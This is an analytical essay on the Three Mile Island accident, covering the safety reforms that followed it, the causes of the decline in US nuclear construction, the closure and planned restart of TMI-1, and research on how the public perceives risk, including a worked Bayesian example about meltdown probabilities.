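The reforms probably made reactors safer, although it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from them. One common measure of safety is the number of scrams, or emergency reactor shutdowns. The *Federal Reform* article reports that unplanned automatic scrams fell from an average of 7.3 per reactor in 1980 to 4.5 in 1985, and that by 2001 at least half of the reporting plants had none in a year.

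A scram means that a safety system has worked, so it is not itself an accident. But each one starts with something going wrong and requires the operators to respond correctly, as they failed to do on March 28. Fewer scrams mean fewer chances to repeat that failure. Companies also had a financial reason to reduce scrams even without new rules, because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, treats the steady improvement in performance as proof of INPO's influence, but the NRC's reforms took effect over the same years, and nobody can separate their effects.

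Meltdowns matter more, but they are too rare to settle the question. The United States had about 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and has had very roughly 4,500 since, with no further meltdown at a power plant. If the risk had been the same throughout, there would be about an 8 percent chance that the one meltdown would have come in the first 400. This leaves out the 1966 accident near Detroit, which involved a very different kind of reactor. The record suggests that the risk fell but doesn't prove it.

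Critics accept that regulation became stricter after 1979 but argue that it did not stay strict. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes a backlash in the 1990s, when a Republican Congress moved to cut the NRC's staff by almost half and to restrict its inspections. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, a leader of the backlash, had been at the hearing where Kemeny presented his report. He threatened to cut the agency's funding unless it went easier on the industry, and by the end of the decade the fines it issued had dropped sharply.

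Fewer fines could mean that plants were breaking fewer rules, and the fall in scrams fits that explanation. But The Nation also cites a study by three political scientists who concluded that enforcement had softened considerably. Henry Myers, who had been Udall's science adviser, told the magazine that there had been no serious oversight for twenty years.

The critics' best example is Davis-Besse, the plant that had the stuck valve in 1977. In 2001 the NRC suspected that reactors of its type might have cracks in the lid of the pressure vessel, and wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner asked for more time, and the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC had resident inspectors at the plant,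 and INPO had been evaluating it for two decades.

More warnings followed. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that has criticized reactor safety since the 1970s, counted 14 of what it called "near-misses" at American plants in 2010. None damaged a core, but inadequate training was among the causes. The group also found that the NRC audited only about 5 percent of the activities at each plant in a year.

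## Did the accident cause the decline of US nuclear power?

The common story is that Three Mile Island stopped the United States from building nuclear plants. A year after the accident, Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten* recalled that the chief environmentalist at a New England utility had predicted "the end of nuclear power" within hours of it. After 1979, the NRC issued no permits to build reactors until 2012. The usual explanation is that the accident led to stricter rules, which made plants so slow and expensive to build that utilities gave up. Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* says that costs "went through the roof" for the plants under construction in 1979, about a third of the US fleet, and that the country stopped building as a result.

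If the accident caused the decline, it did far more than change operators' exams, and it was one of the most powerful warning shots any industry has had. But the industry may already have been failing for other reasons, in which case the halt in construction is weak evidence of how alarmed people were.

### Orders had already dried up

By Time's count, American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. General Electric had not sold one since 1975. Orders had therefore fallen by about 95 percent before the accident at TMI-2, which can explain only the drop from two orders to none.

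The energy researchers Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman make the fullest case against the common view that the accident caused the decline in their 2011 essay *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*. They found that before 1979, utilities had already canceled about 40 percent of all the reactors they would ever cancel. The last order of the era came in 1978, and utilities eventually canceled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. *Light Water: How the Nuclear Dream Dissolved*, one of the standard histories of the industry, was published in 1978, the year before the accident. Hultman and Koomey's 2013 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* repeats the 40 percent figure for cancellations between 1960 and 2010.

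The fall in orders is the strongest evidence for this case. The 40 percent figure is weaker, because the other 60 percent of cancellations came in 1979 or later. The fate of the reactors ordered after 1973 is weaker still, because the accident could have led utilities to abandon some of them.

The economists Roma Poberejsky and Guillaume Gex make this point in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (2024). Utilities had abandoned only three reactors under construction before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. Most of the earlier cancellations must therefore have been of plants on which construction had not begun, which cost much less to give up than a half-finished reactor. The industry's situation clearly got worse around 1980, but the accident was only one of several things that happened at about that time.

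### Why utilities stopped ordering

The most important cause was slower growth in electricity demand. From about 1960 until the early 1970s, demand grew by around 7 percent a year, which doubles it in a decade. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to about 3 percent a year, which raises demand by only a third in a decade. A plant could take ten years to build, so a utility that had ordered reactors to meet 7 percent growth found demand growing at only 3 percent.

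Many utilities kept building because they expected fast growth to return, which left them with spare capacity. Utilities usually aim for generating capacity 15 to 20 percent above peak demand, to cover breakdowns. Koomey and Hultman calculate that this reserve margin was 27 percent nationally in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and that it stayed between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. A company with that much spare capacity had little reason to order a reactor, however safe it thought reactors were. Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, was already making this argument in January 1980.

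Interest rates also peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. Most of the cost of a nuclear plant comes before it sells any electricity, so its owner pays interest for years before earning any revenue. But 20 percent exaggerates the burden, because inflation was high too. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* notes that the rate on reactor construction loans, after inflation, was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Borrowing became expensive in real terms after 1981, when inflation fell faster than interest rates did. That was too late to explain the collapse in orders, but it was a good reason not to start ordering again.

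Some of the industry's problems were its own fault. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, companies rushed into building much larger reactors before they had much experience with smaller ones. Some started construction with as little as 10 percent of the design finished. The larger plants were supposed to be cheaper per unit of power, and the Energy Information Administration found that they would have been if they had taken no longer to build. But they took longer, and the delays cost more than the larger size saved.

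Finally, a 1978 law let independent companies compete to supply power. Under the old system, a utility could often recover the cost of an overpriced plant from its customers. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, argues that the new markets put this risk on investors, who did not want it. Independent generation rose from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Competition helps explain why reactor orders never recovered, though it can't have caused much of their fall before 1979.

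Koomey and Hultman conclude that these factors together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. But one of these factors is the public's loss of confidence in the industry, and they call Three Mile Island a pivotal event in that loss, so they attribute part of the accident's effect to other causes. Their conclusion probably holds even if loss of confidence is excluded, because slow demand and surplus capacity were enough to stop most orders.

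### The plants that were half built

Utilities had 94 reactors under construction when the accident happened. They finished 52 and canceled 42. The accident probably harmed these projects the most, because their owners had already committed to them and could no longer avoid the new rules by not ordering a reactor.

The best cost figures come from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which covers 349 reactors in seven countries. They are "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, as if the plant were built in one night. Among American reactors that were under construction during the accident and later finished, the median overnight cost was 2.8 times that of earlier American reactors. According to Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, American plants finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but later reactors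 of the same types took 150 to 200.

Three Mile Island can't account for all of the factor of 2.8, because costs were already soaring before the accident. Among the 48 reactors that companies began between 1967 and 1972 and finished before the accident, costs rose from $600–900 per kilowatt of capacity to about $1,800–2,500, which Lovering and colleagues put at 23 percent a year. At that rate, costs multiply by 2.8 in five years. The reactors still unfinished in 1979 were mostly begun later, so they would have been more expensive even without the accident. Nobody can say how much more, because growth of 23 percent a year could not have lasted long.

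Construction times are better evidence of a sudden shock. The shortest construction time stayed at around five years for plants begun between 1966 and 1972. It rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974 and then fell. If delays had been getting steadily worse, plants begun in 1976 should have taken longer than those begun in 1974. Koomey and Hultman suggest that the 1973 and 1974 plants were far enough along in 1979 for changes to be very disruptive, while later plants were easier to alter.

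The accident could have raised construction costs through backfitting, the changes that the NRC ordered to plants already being built. The NRC used this power widely after the accident, and Pielke argues in the second part of *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that backfitting raised costs more than any other regulatory tool of the period. Moving a pipe on a drawing costs very little, but moving one that has already been welded in place, approved by inspectors and surrounded by other pipes can cost a great deal. The Energy Information Administration's figures fit this account. After inflation, the cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for plants begun in 1966–67 to $3,100 for plants begun in 1974–75. About three-quarters of the increase was for more labor, materials, equipment and land, and the rest was for financing and rising prices during construction.

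But the rules cannot explain all of the delays and costs. Utilities with too much capacity sometimes slowed construction on purpose, which would produce the same long delays in the same years. Time blamed safety and environmental concerns for stretching construction from seven years in 1970 to twelve in 1980, so the delays had been growing for most of a decade before the accident. Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* points out that costs and construction times varied enormously among the plants under way in 1979, although they all had the same regulator. Management probably explains some of that variation. Utilities that ran their own construction projects had lower costs than those that hired someone else to run them, and they learned more from one plant to the next.

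The accident very likely made many of these 94 plants slower and more expensive to build, and some of the canceled ones would probably have been finished without it. The evidence doesn't support a precise number, because a utility that canceled a half-built reactor in 1982 might have been facing new rules, unsold electricity and high interest rates at the same time, and removing any one of these might have been enough to save the reactor.

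### Did France avoid the same problem?

France is a useful comparison because it built dozens of similar reactors over the same years without an accident like Three Mile Island. In 1980, Time reported that France had 15 reactors running, 31 under construction and 22 more planned.

Koomey and Hultman count rising reactor costs in France against the common story, along with rising costs and delays in Germany and Britain. If reactors became more expensive in countries that had not had a comparable accident, such an accident was not necessary to raise costs. But AEI's *Can America Build Nuclear Again Part 1*, which compares 91 American reactors with 66 French ones, finds that costs and construction times rose sharply for American plants under way in 1979, while French costs rose only modestly. France also built its standard 900-megawatt reactors very consistently through the late 1970s and early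 1980s.

In *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016), Koomey, Hultman and Arnulf Grubler, who had studied the French program, accused Lovering and colleagues of ignoring problems with the French figures. They also objected that leaving out interest hides part of the cost of a delay. Both complaints may be fair, but the errors would have to be very large to remove the difference between the two countries.

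The accident is one possible reason American plants were unusually expensive. Another is that the United States had dozens of companies building different plants, often before the designs were finished, while France had a single state-owned utility that repeatedly ordered the same design. Costs fell in South Korea, where one utility also owns and operates all the reactors. The comparison with France shows that the American experience was not inevitable, but France differed in too many other ways for us to work out how much of that experience to blame on Three Mile Island.

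### Two hundred missing reactors?

Poberejsky and Gex try to solve this problem by comparing the United States with several countries at once. Their method, called synthetic control, takes a weighted average of other countries and chooses the weights so that the average matches the United States as closely as possible before 1979. The average stands in for a United States that never had the accident. If the two match closely until 1979 and then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect of the accident.

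| Year | Reactors in the US | Reactors in the synthetic US | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 15 | 2 | −13 |
| 1970 | 78 | 49 | −29 |
| 1980 | 119 | 116 | −3 |
| 1990 | 114 | 199 | 85 |
| 2000 | 105 | 225 | 120 |
| 2010 | 105 | 295 | 190 |
| 2020 | 96 | 284 | 188 |

Poberejsky and Gex conclude that the accident cost the country about 200 reactors, enough to triple its fleet.

This depends heavily on which countries go into the average. Belgium, Spain and Sweden also cut back their nuclear programs, but the economists left them out because the accident might have influenced them too. Excluding them for that reason is sensible, but it leaves mostly countries that kept building, such as France, Japan and the Soviet Union. An average of those countries will always predict that the United States would have kept building too. The Soviet Union also seems a poor guide to what a private utility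 in Ohio with a 35 percent reserve margin would have done.

A second problem with the table is that the real US program was already growing more slowly than the synthetic one before the accident. Between 1970 and 1980 the synthetic United States gained 67 reactors, while the real one gained 41. Their totals match in 1980 only because the real country started the decade well ahead. Some of the later gap would therefore have opened even without the accident.

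Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors by 1978. Poberejsky and Gex argue that demand had not suddenly changed, since 94 reactors were under construction in 1979. But utilities had decided to build those reactors years earlier, so orders are a better measure of what they wanted in 1978.

Patents in one category of nuclear physics, "obtaining energy from radioactive sources", fell from about 250 a year worldwide before the accident to around 30 in 1980. Poberejsky and Gex used other kinds of nuclear patents to estimate how many there would have been without the accident. They had also found that, over 65 years, each extra patent in this category was associated with reactors about 7 megawatts larger. From these figures, they estimate that new reactors would now produce about 4,000 megawatts each instead of 1,250. By their estimate, nuclear power could then have supplied 94 percent of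 American electricity, avoided 55 billion tons of carbon dioxide and prevented 2.3 million deaths from air pollution.

These figures are not credible estimates of the accident's effects. Patents in the separate categories for reactors and nuclear power plants did not fall in the same way. A correlation between patents and reactor size also doesn't mean that more patents would have produced reactors three times as large, or that utilities would have wanted them. The step from patents to larger reactors accounts for about 70 percent of the extra capacity. Without it, the estimates of avoided emissions and deaths fall by almost half, and they still rely on the 200 missing reactors.

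### A world without the accident

If utilities had finished all 42 of the half-built reactors they canceled, they would have added less than a quarter of the number that Poberejsky and Gex consider missing. They would never have finished all of them, because some of the projects were in serious trouble for reasons unrelated to the accident. One group of Washington State utilities tried to build five plants on three sites with three different designs, and its effort ended in what was then one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history.

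If utilities had finished a quarter to a half of the 42, roughly guessing, the United States would have had 10 to 20 more reactors by the 1990s, and the ones it did finish would have opened sooner and cost less. The nuclear industry would have been noticeably larger, but the country's energy system would have been much the same.

The other missing reactors would have had to come from new orders, and there would very probably have been few of those in the 1980s. Utilities had ordered only two reactors in 1978, before the accident, and had even less reason to order more once the surplus continued and borrowing became expensive. The 1990s and later are much harder to judge. Poberejsky and Gex make a reasonable argument that a long break in construction itself raises costs, because companies forget how to build reactors and repeat expensive mistakes. When construction resumed at the Vogtle plant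 in Georgia in 2013, the project helped bankrupt Westinghouse's nuclear business. If the country had gone on building one or two reactors a year, the next one might have been affordable, but that would have required orders that utilities had little reason to place.

If this accident had not happened, a different one might have. The weaknesses in training and instruments that Three Mile Island exposed would have remained, so the next operators to face a stuck valve might have made the same mistakes. Estimates that simply remove the accident from history are therefore based on the assumption that no similar one would have followed.

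We can be fairly confident that the accident did not start the decline, and that it made things worse for plants already under construction. Even without it, few new orders would probably have followed in the next decade, though this is less certain. We don't know how many reactors the country would have today if the accident hadn't happened. We therefore shouldn't treat the halt in construction as a measure of public alarm, or as proof that a contained accident can stop an industry by itself. The polls and the new rules are much clearer evidence.

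### The other reactor closes, and may reopen

TMI-1 ran for 34 years after its restart in 1985, and it closed because it was losing money. If fear of the site had been decisive, TMI-1 would have been an obvious reactor to shut down sooner.

Exelon, which owned the Unit 1 reactor (TMI-1), announced in May 2017 that it would shut the reactor, although the license ran until 2034. *Why did the Three Mile Island Unit 1 reactor close?* (Pell, Hearty and Allard, 2022) attributes the closure mainly to cheap natural gas. Pennsylvania was at the center of the boom in fracking, which releases gas from shale rock, and gas-fired plants drove down the price of electricity. The regional grid holds auctions to decide which plants will cover future demand, and TMI-1 had been too expensive to win a place since 2014. Pennsylvania's subsidies for clean energy did not cover nuclear power. A bill to include it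 would have cost about $500 million a year. The American Petroleum Institute helped pay for a campaign against the bill, which never reached a vote.

The public hardly reacted to the closure. In a March 2019 poll, 55 percent of Pennsylvania voters wanted nuclear power in the state's long-term plans, and 50 percent supported the change to the subsidies. Pell and colleagues expected local people to protest the closure, or at least to have strong opinions about it, but found that most were indifferent. The reactor shut down on September 20, 2019.

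Five years later its owner, now called Constellation, announced that it would restart the reactor to supply Microsoft. The two companies signed a 20-year contract in 2024 for the plant to feed carbon-free power into the regional grid, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Clean Energy Site Clears Environmental Hurdle*. Constellation renamed the plant the Crane Clean Energy Center. It can reopen the plant, which closed because of the price of electricity, because Microsoft is willing to pay more. Demand for electricity is also rising again, partly because of data centers. This fits Koomey and Hultman's explanation of the decline. But restarting an old reactor costs far less than building a new one, so the restart does not show that utilities would order new reactors on the same terms.

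The plant was still shut in the autumn of 2026. World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports that the federal government has lent Constellation $1 billion to restart it, and that in June 2026 the federal energy regulator let the company transfer grid connection rights for 760 megawatts from a plant it owns in Philadelphia. In September the NRC finished its environmental review and found no significant impact. Constellation had also asked the agency for an exemption and three license changes, and said it was on track to return 835 megawatts to the grid in 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026). Nuclear News' *NRC posts hearing notice for Crane license amendments* (2026) lists the emergency plan among the documents the company has to revise.

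TMI-1 is one of three closed plants that American companies are trying to revive, with up to $4.4 billion in federal loans. All three shut down largely because their electricity cost too much, according to the Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks the owners could make the plants safe to run if they spent enough, but says they are not doing so. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after decommissioning began. Palisades in Michigan, the plant closest to doing so, began loading fuel in August 2026 but had to pause when a fuel assembly tilted over.

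## Why did an accident without deaths signal so much danger?

Three Mile Island damaged nuclear power's reputation even though it killed no one. Psychologists already had reason to think that people don't judge technologies just by how many deaths they cause. In the 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, asked people to compare the risks of ordinary activities and technologies. Many respondents expected nuclear power to kill very few people in a normal year but still considered it the riskiest item on the list.

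### Thirty risks and two dimensions

*Rating the Risks* (1979) reports a survey in which four groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk, including motorcycles, vaccinations and nuclear power. Respondents gave the safest one a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so 200 meant twenty times as risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. Members of the Active Club, a business and professional group, ranked it eighth, and experts in risk assessment ranked it 20th.

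Slovic's group found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items, and the experts' risk scores followed them so closely that the experts apparently took risk to mean deaths per year. The other groups' scores followed the estimates only moderately. The disagreement over nuclear power came largely from how people imagined a disastrous year. When the researchers asked how many more people would die in such a year than in an average one, almost 40 percent gave answers that implied over 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than a quarter implied at least 100,000. An accident without deaths can alarm people who imagine a disaster on that scale, because it makes one look more likely.

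Respondents also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether the harm is delayed. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad extreme on all nine. X-rays scored much better, although they also expose people to radiation.

Many of these ratings overlapped. For example, people usually considered the risks they chose to take well known and controllable. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying dimensions, reduced the list to two, which were much the same for every group. Slovic's review in *Science*, *Perception of risk* (1987), calls them dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard is high in dread risk if it seems catastrophic, deadly and out of control, and high in unknown risk if it seems new, invisible and poorly understood. Handguns are high only in dread risk,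 and microwave ovens in the 1970s were high only in unknown risk. Nuclear power was high in both.

Dread was closely tied to how risky people thought something was. Slovic's group could predict the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly from ratings of dread and deadliness and estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics. The gap between experts and the public has lasted. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) reports that most radiation experts rate nuclear power and its waste as less risky than the public does, but worry more than the public about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses.

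The groups surveyed did not represent the whole country, and their average ratings explain little about why one person fears reactors and a neighbor doesn't. A bigger limitation for understanding Three Mile Island is that Slovic's team collected the ratings before the accident. People already dreaded nuclear power then, yet more Americans favored building plants than opposed it, so dread alone can't explain why opinion shifted in the spring of 1979.

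### What people took the accident to mean

An accident without deaths can cause alarm through its signal value, which is how far people take it as a sign that similar or worse accidents are likely. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) gives the example of a train wreck that kills many people. It may disturb few beyond the victims' families and friends, because everyone already knows that trains sometimes crash. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetic engineering laboratory may cause much more concern if people conclude that nobody really understands or controls the risk.

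Slovic's 1987 review offers evidence that an accident's signal value depends on the hazard's levels of dread and unknown risk. People judged how strongly an accident with each of 30 hazards would warn society that similar or more destructive ones might follow, and they tended to rate the warning strongest for hazards high on both dimensions. This is suggestive, but the accidents were hypothetical. The finding is also slightly circular, since anyone who calls a technology poorly understood has almost said that an accident would teach them something.

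Signal value also depends on how investigators explain the accident. Time's *Energy*, published just before the Kemeny Commission reported in 1979, said that supporters of nuclear power had hoped for a finding that the accident was a rare and isolated sequence of failures. The accident would then have had no implications for the other 72 American plants, or for the 88 that had permission to build. But the commission blamed the people at the plant and also the regulators and manufacturers, who were responsible for other reactors too. Opponents of new plants overtook supporters in the next Harris poll. No pollster asked whether the report had changed people's minds, but we would expect this shift if they had stopped thinking of the accident as a fluke.

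### How a risk grows as people talk about it

Kasperson and colleagues, most of them at Clark University in Massachusetts, wanted to combine this psychology with research on the media and politics. They used the term "social amplification of risk" for the process by which media, institutions and social groups enlarge or shrink the public effect of an event. They borrowed their model from communications theory. Scientists, agencies, reporters, activists and friends act as amplifiers, which receive information about a risk, strengthen some parts of it, drop others and pass it on.

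The process has two stages. In the first, information spreads, and it alarms people more if there is a lot of it, if experts dispute it, if somebody dramatizes it or if it brings up frightening images. The week of the accident had all of these, from hundreds of reporters to the hydrogen bubble. In the second stage, people and institutions work out what the information means and respond. Kasperson and colleagues propose four pathways for this, each of which has a plausible example from Three Mile Island:

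| Pathway | How it works | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Heuristics and values | People simplify a complicated risk with mental shortcuts, and their values decide which risks matter | A recent film had made a worse accident easy to picture |
| Social group relationships | Groups make the risk a political cause, and their members' views harden | Residents organized to keep TMI-1 closed |
| Signal value | People treat the event as news about future accidents | Most Americans thought it could happen at other plants |
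| Stigmatization | People avoid a place or technology that they associate with bad images | Some households near the plant considered moving |

The responses have effects of their own, which prompt further responses. After the accident, operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although Kasperson and colleagues say shutdown and startup are by far the riskiest phases of operation. The effects can also reach companies that did nothing wrong. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, French producers at first expected to gain, but worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by over 25 percent, regardless of who made it.

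Utilities had nearly stopped ordering reactors before March 1979, so Kasperson and colleagues attribute too much to amplification when they count nuclear energy's weaker position among the accident's effects. But the accident did ruin the finances of the plant's owner and change the rules for every other American utility, which nobody would have predicted from the radiation doses.

### Does the theory predict anything?

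*Social amplification of risk* (1989) tested these ideas on a database of 128 hazard events, mostly from the previous ten years. It concluded that amplification substantially shaped the events' social and economic effects, in ways related to the kind of risk involved.

A later, more detailed version, *Incorporating Structural Models Into Research on the Social Amplification of Risk* (Burns, Slovic and colleagues, 1993), analyzed 108 events, almost all in North America between 1976 and 1987. Students at the University of Oregon read a very short description of each event and rated how incompetent the managers seemed, how much danger remained for other people, and how willing they would be to worry, get involved in politics or take other action. Three scientists rated the physical harm, and a news database supplied the number of follow-up stories. A panel of 12 professionals from fields such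 as law and journalism estimated each event's political and economic impact.

The number of people killed or injured had no significant direct effect on how strongly the students wanted to respond. A collision between a van and a pickup truck that killed five people scored 1.15 for willingness to act, while a cancer-causing pesticide in flour and pancake mix scored 5.08. The students responded more strongly when the event exposed many people or a large area, when managers seemed incompetent, and when they expected more harm. These three factors explained 71 percent of the variation in their responses.

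Three Mile Island fits this pattern well, because it exposed about 2 million people to a little radiation, killed nobody and made the plant's owner look incompetent. But 71 percent probably overstates how well the model works. The same students rated both the danger and their own response from the same few words, so an event that sounded bad would have scored high on everything. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that students' predictions of their own behavior may be a poor guide to what the public does. The panel also estimated each event's impact in hindsight.

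Critics of the framework object that it can explain any reaction after the fact. Kasperson and colleagues write that direct experience of a hazard can be reassuring, as it is for most drivers, or alarming, as it is for people who live through a flood. If Americans had shrugged off Three Mile Island, a researcher could have called that attenuation, the framework's word for making a risk seem smaller, and explained it by other pathways. So the framework is compatible with both the inoculation hypothesis and its opposite. Kasperson and colleagues acknowledged in 1988 that its power to predict "must await the test of time".

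One reply is that specific versions of the theory can turn out to be false. Burns and colleagues could have found that casualties drove the students' responses, but they didn't. Another reply comes from experiments in which people passed messages from one to the next. Jagiello and Hills (2018) cite a 2015 study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which the risk conveyed by a message about a controversial topic grew along the way. In Jagiello and Hills's own experiment, the messages also became more negative, especially when people dreaded the topic.

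The framework also makes at least one testable prediction. Kasperson (2012), in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation*, says that events are most likely to have wide effects if people dread them, understand them poorly or both. Researchers can measure dread before an accident, and Slovic's group had done so. Anyone who had read their results in 1978 could have predicted that a reactor accident would cause much more alarm than its death toll seemed to justify, but not how much more or whether it would last. Kasperson now also gives distrust of institutions an important role, which fits what happened in 1979 but adds another variable that researchers can adjust after the event.

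Kasperson and colleagues say that there is no "true" risk separate from the way people experience it, even though the word "amplification" suggests a correct level of concern that society then turns up or down. If they are right, we can't use their theory to judge whether the public overreacted. For that, we have to look at what the accident showed about reactors.

### What the experts had promised

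How surprising the accident was depends on what experts had said beforehand. In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in damage. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and called the probability of such an accident "exceedingly low", at around one in a million per reactor-year. The commission admitted that nobody knew the exact probability or ever would.

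The government wanted a better estimate of the risk than a poll could give, so in 1972 it commissioned a team under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to calculate it. The team started with an initial failure, such as a broken pipe, and listed the safety systems that would then have to work. It used data on pumps, valves and human error to estimate how often each system would fail, then combined these estimates to get the chance of an accident that had never happened at a plant of this kind.

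The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. With the 100 reactors the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant one melt every 200 years. The most likely melt would kill nobody. The chance of an accident at any of the 100 plants killing 1,000 people or more was one in a million per year, about the same as the chance of a meteor killing that many by hitting an American town.

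Anyone who doubted these figures in March 1979 had support from some outside experts. The Union of Concerned Scientists had published a critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors*, in 1977. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, the study's executive summary presented the low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty". The NRC ordered an outside review, and in January 1979, about two months before the accident, it withdrew its endorsement of the summary.

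### How much should one meltdown change your mind?

Suppose that somebody in early 1979 was 90 percent confident in the official figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years and gave the other 10 percent to an invented rival figure, twenty times higher, of one in 1,000. The Kemeny Commission says American plants had run for more than 400 reactor-years by the time of the accident, so we will assume 450. We can then compare the probability of at least one melt under each figure.

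| | Official view (1 in 20,000) | Rival view (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the accident | 90% | 10% |
| Chance of at least one melt in 450 reactor-years | 2.2% | 36% |
| The two multiplied together | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Belief after the accident | 36% | 64% |

The last row comes from dividing each product by their total, 5.6 percent. After a single accident, the rival view has gone from unlikely to more likely than not. The result hardly depends on the exact number of reactor-years, since using 400 gives 65 percent. It depends much more on the starting probability. Someone who initially gave the rival view a 1 percent chance should raise it to about 14 percent, and could reasonably remain fairly calm.

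Years without an accident are much weaker evidence than an accident. The Reactor Safety Study noted that reactors of this type had run for some 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. The official view gave a 99 percent chance of such a record and the rival view gave 82 percent, so the record should have lowered a 10 percent belief in the rival view only to about 8 percent. After the accident, it would have taken roughly 2,900 more reactor-years without a melt, or about 40 years of running the 72 other reactors, to bring the belief back down from 64 percent to 10. American reactors have since passed that total, so on their record alone the rival view now deserves less belief than it did before the accident.

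The example simplifies what happened, because nobody knew in 1979 that half the core had melted. A careful person could only have revised their estimate of the risk based on a badly damaged core, which was less surprising than a melt. The Kemeny Commission also drew a different lesson from the Reactor Safety Study. The study had found small leaks much more likely than the large pipe breaks that the NRC worried about, and the commission concluded that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected within 400 reactor-years. This seems to contradict the 2 percent in the table, but the two are consistent if the commission meant a leak of this kind, which could lead to a melt but usually wouldn't. On that reading, the study had identified the danger and the NRC had failed to act on the finding, which is a reason to trust the study more and the NRC less.

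### Didn't the containment work?

Supporters of nuclear power can reply that a meltdown that kills nobody is good news. Thomas Pigford, the nuclear engineering professor on the Kemeny Commission, made this case in a separate statement, *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford*. He argued that the safety equipment had worked despite serious operator mistakes, and that the containment had protected the public. Staff calculations suggested that it would have done so even in a full meltdown. He concluded that any new fears about reactors went far beyond what the investigation had found.

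Pigford was right that the accident contained good news. The Reactor Safety Study had predicted that the containment would eventually fail after a core melt, most likely because molten fuel would melt through the concrete floor. At Three Mile Island, the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel.

But the accident also made melts look more likely. In the worked example, the person's estimate of how often reactors melt rises 4.6-fold, from about 1 in 6,900 reactor-years to 1 in 1,500. To end up less worried, they would have to cut the harm they expect from each melt by a factor of more than 4.6. One successful containment doesn't justify such a large cut by itself. Suppose they began by thinking every containment failure rate from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely. They would expect containment to fail in half of melts. After seeing it hold once, they should expect it to fail in a third. If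 nearly all the harm comes from containment failures, they should end up about three times as worried as they were before the accident.

Engineering knowledge could justify a larger cut, and this is the main disagreement with Pigford. Someone who accepted the staff's calculations about the containment had much more evidence than one lucky result. The public had less reason to accept them, because they came from the same profession that had called such an accident extremely unlikely, and the staff had not checked every way the building might leak. Pigford also argued, correctly, that engineers had already predicted this type of accident, but that makes the failure to prevent it look worse.

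It was therefore reasonable for people to become more worried, at least if they had not been completely sure of the official figures and did not fully trust the containment. But not all of their fears were reasonable. More people believed after the accident than before it that a nuclear power plant could explode like an atomic bomb. The Reactor Safety Study had already explained that this is impossible because the fuel contains too little of the right kind of uranium, and nothing at Three Mile Island cast doubt on that.

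The overall level of fear is also harder to defend than the increase. The study put an individual's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for car accidents. If melts were twenty times as common and no more deadly, the reactor figure would rise to 1 in 250 million. That estimate may be much too low, since the study's charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident, not those who would get cancer later. But it would have to be about 60,000 times too low for reactors to be as deadly as cars. People who still feared reactors more could answer that they had chosen to drive, or that 10,000 deaths in one place are worse than 10,000 scattered over a year. Accident statistics can't refute these judgments about what matters.

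### Are such accidents inevitable?

An accident's signal value should fade once the industry fixes its cause, but the sociologist Charles Perrow thought this accident had no cause that the industry could fix. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which opens with Three Mile Island, he argues that some systems produce serious accidents because of how they are built, however hard people try to prevent them.

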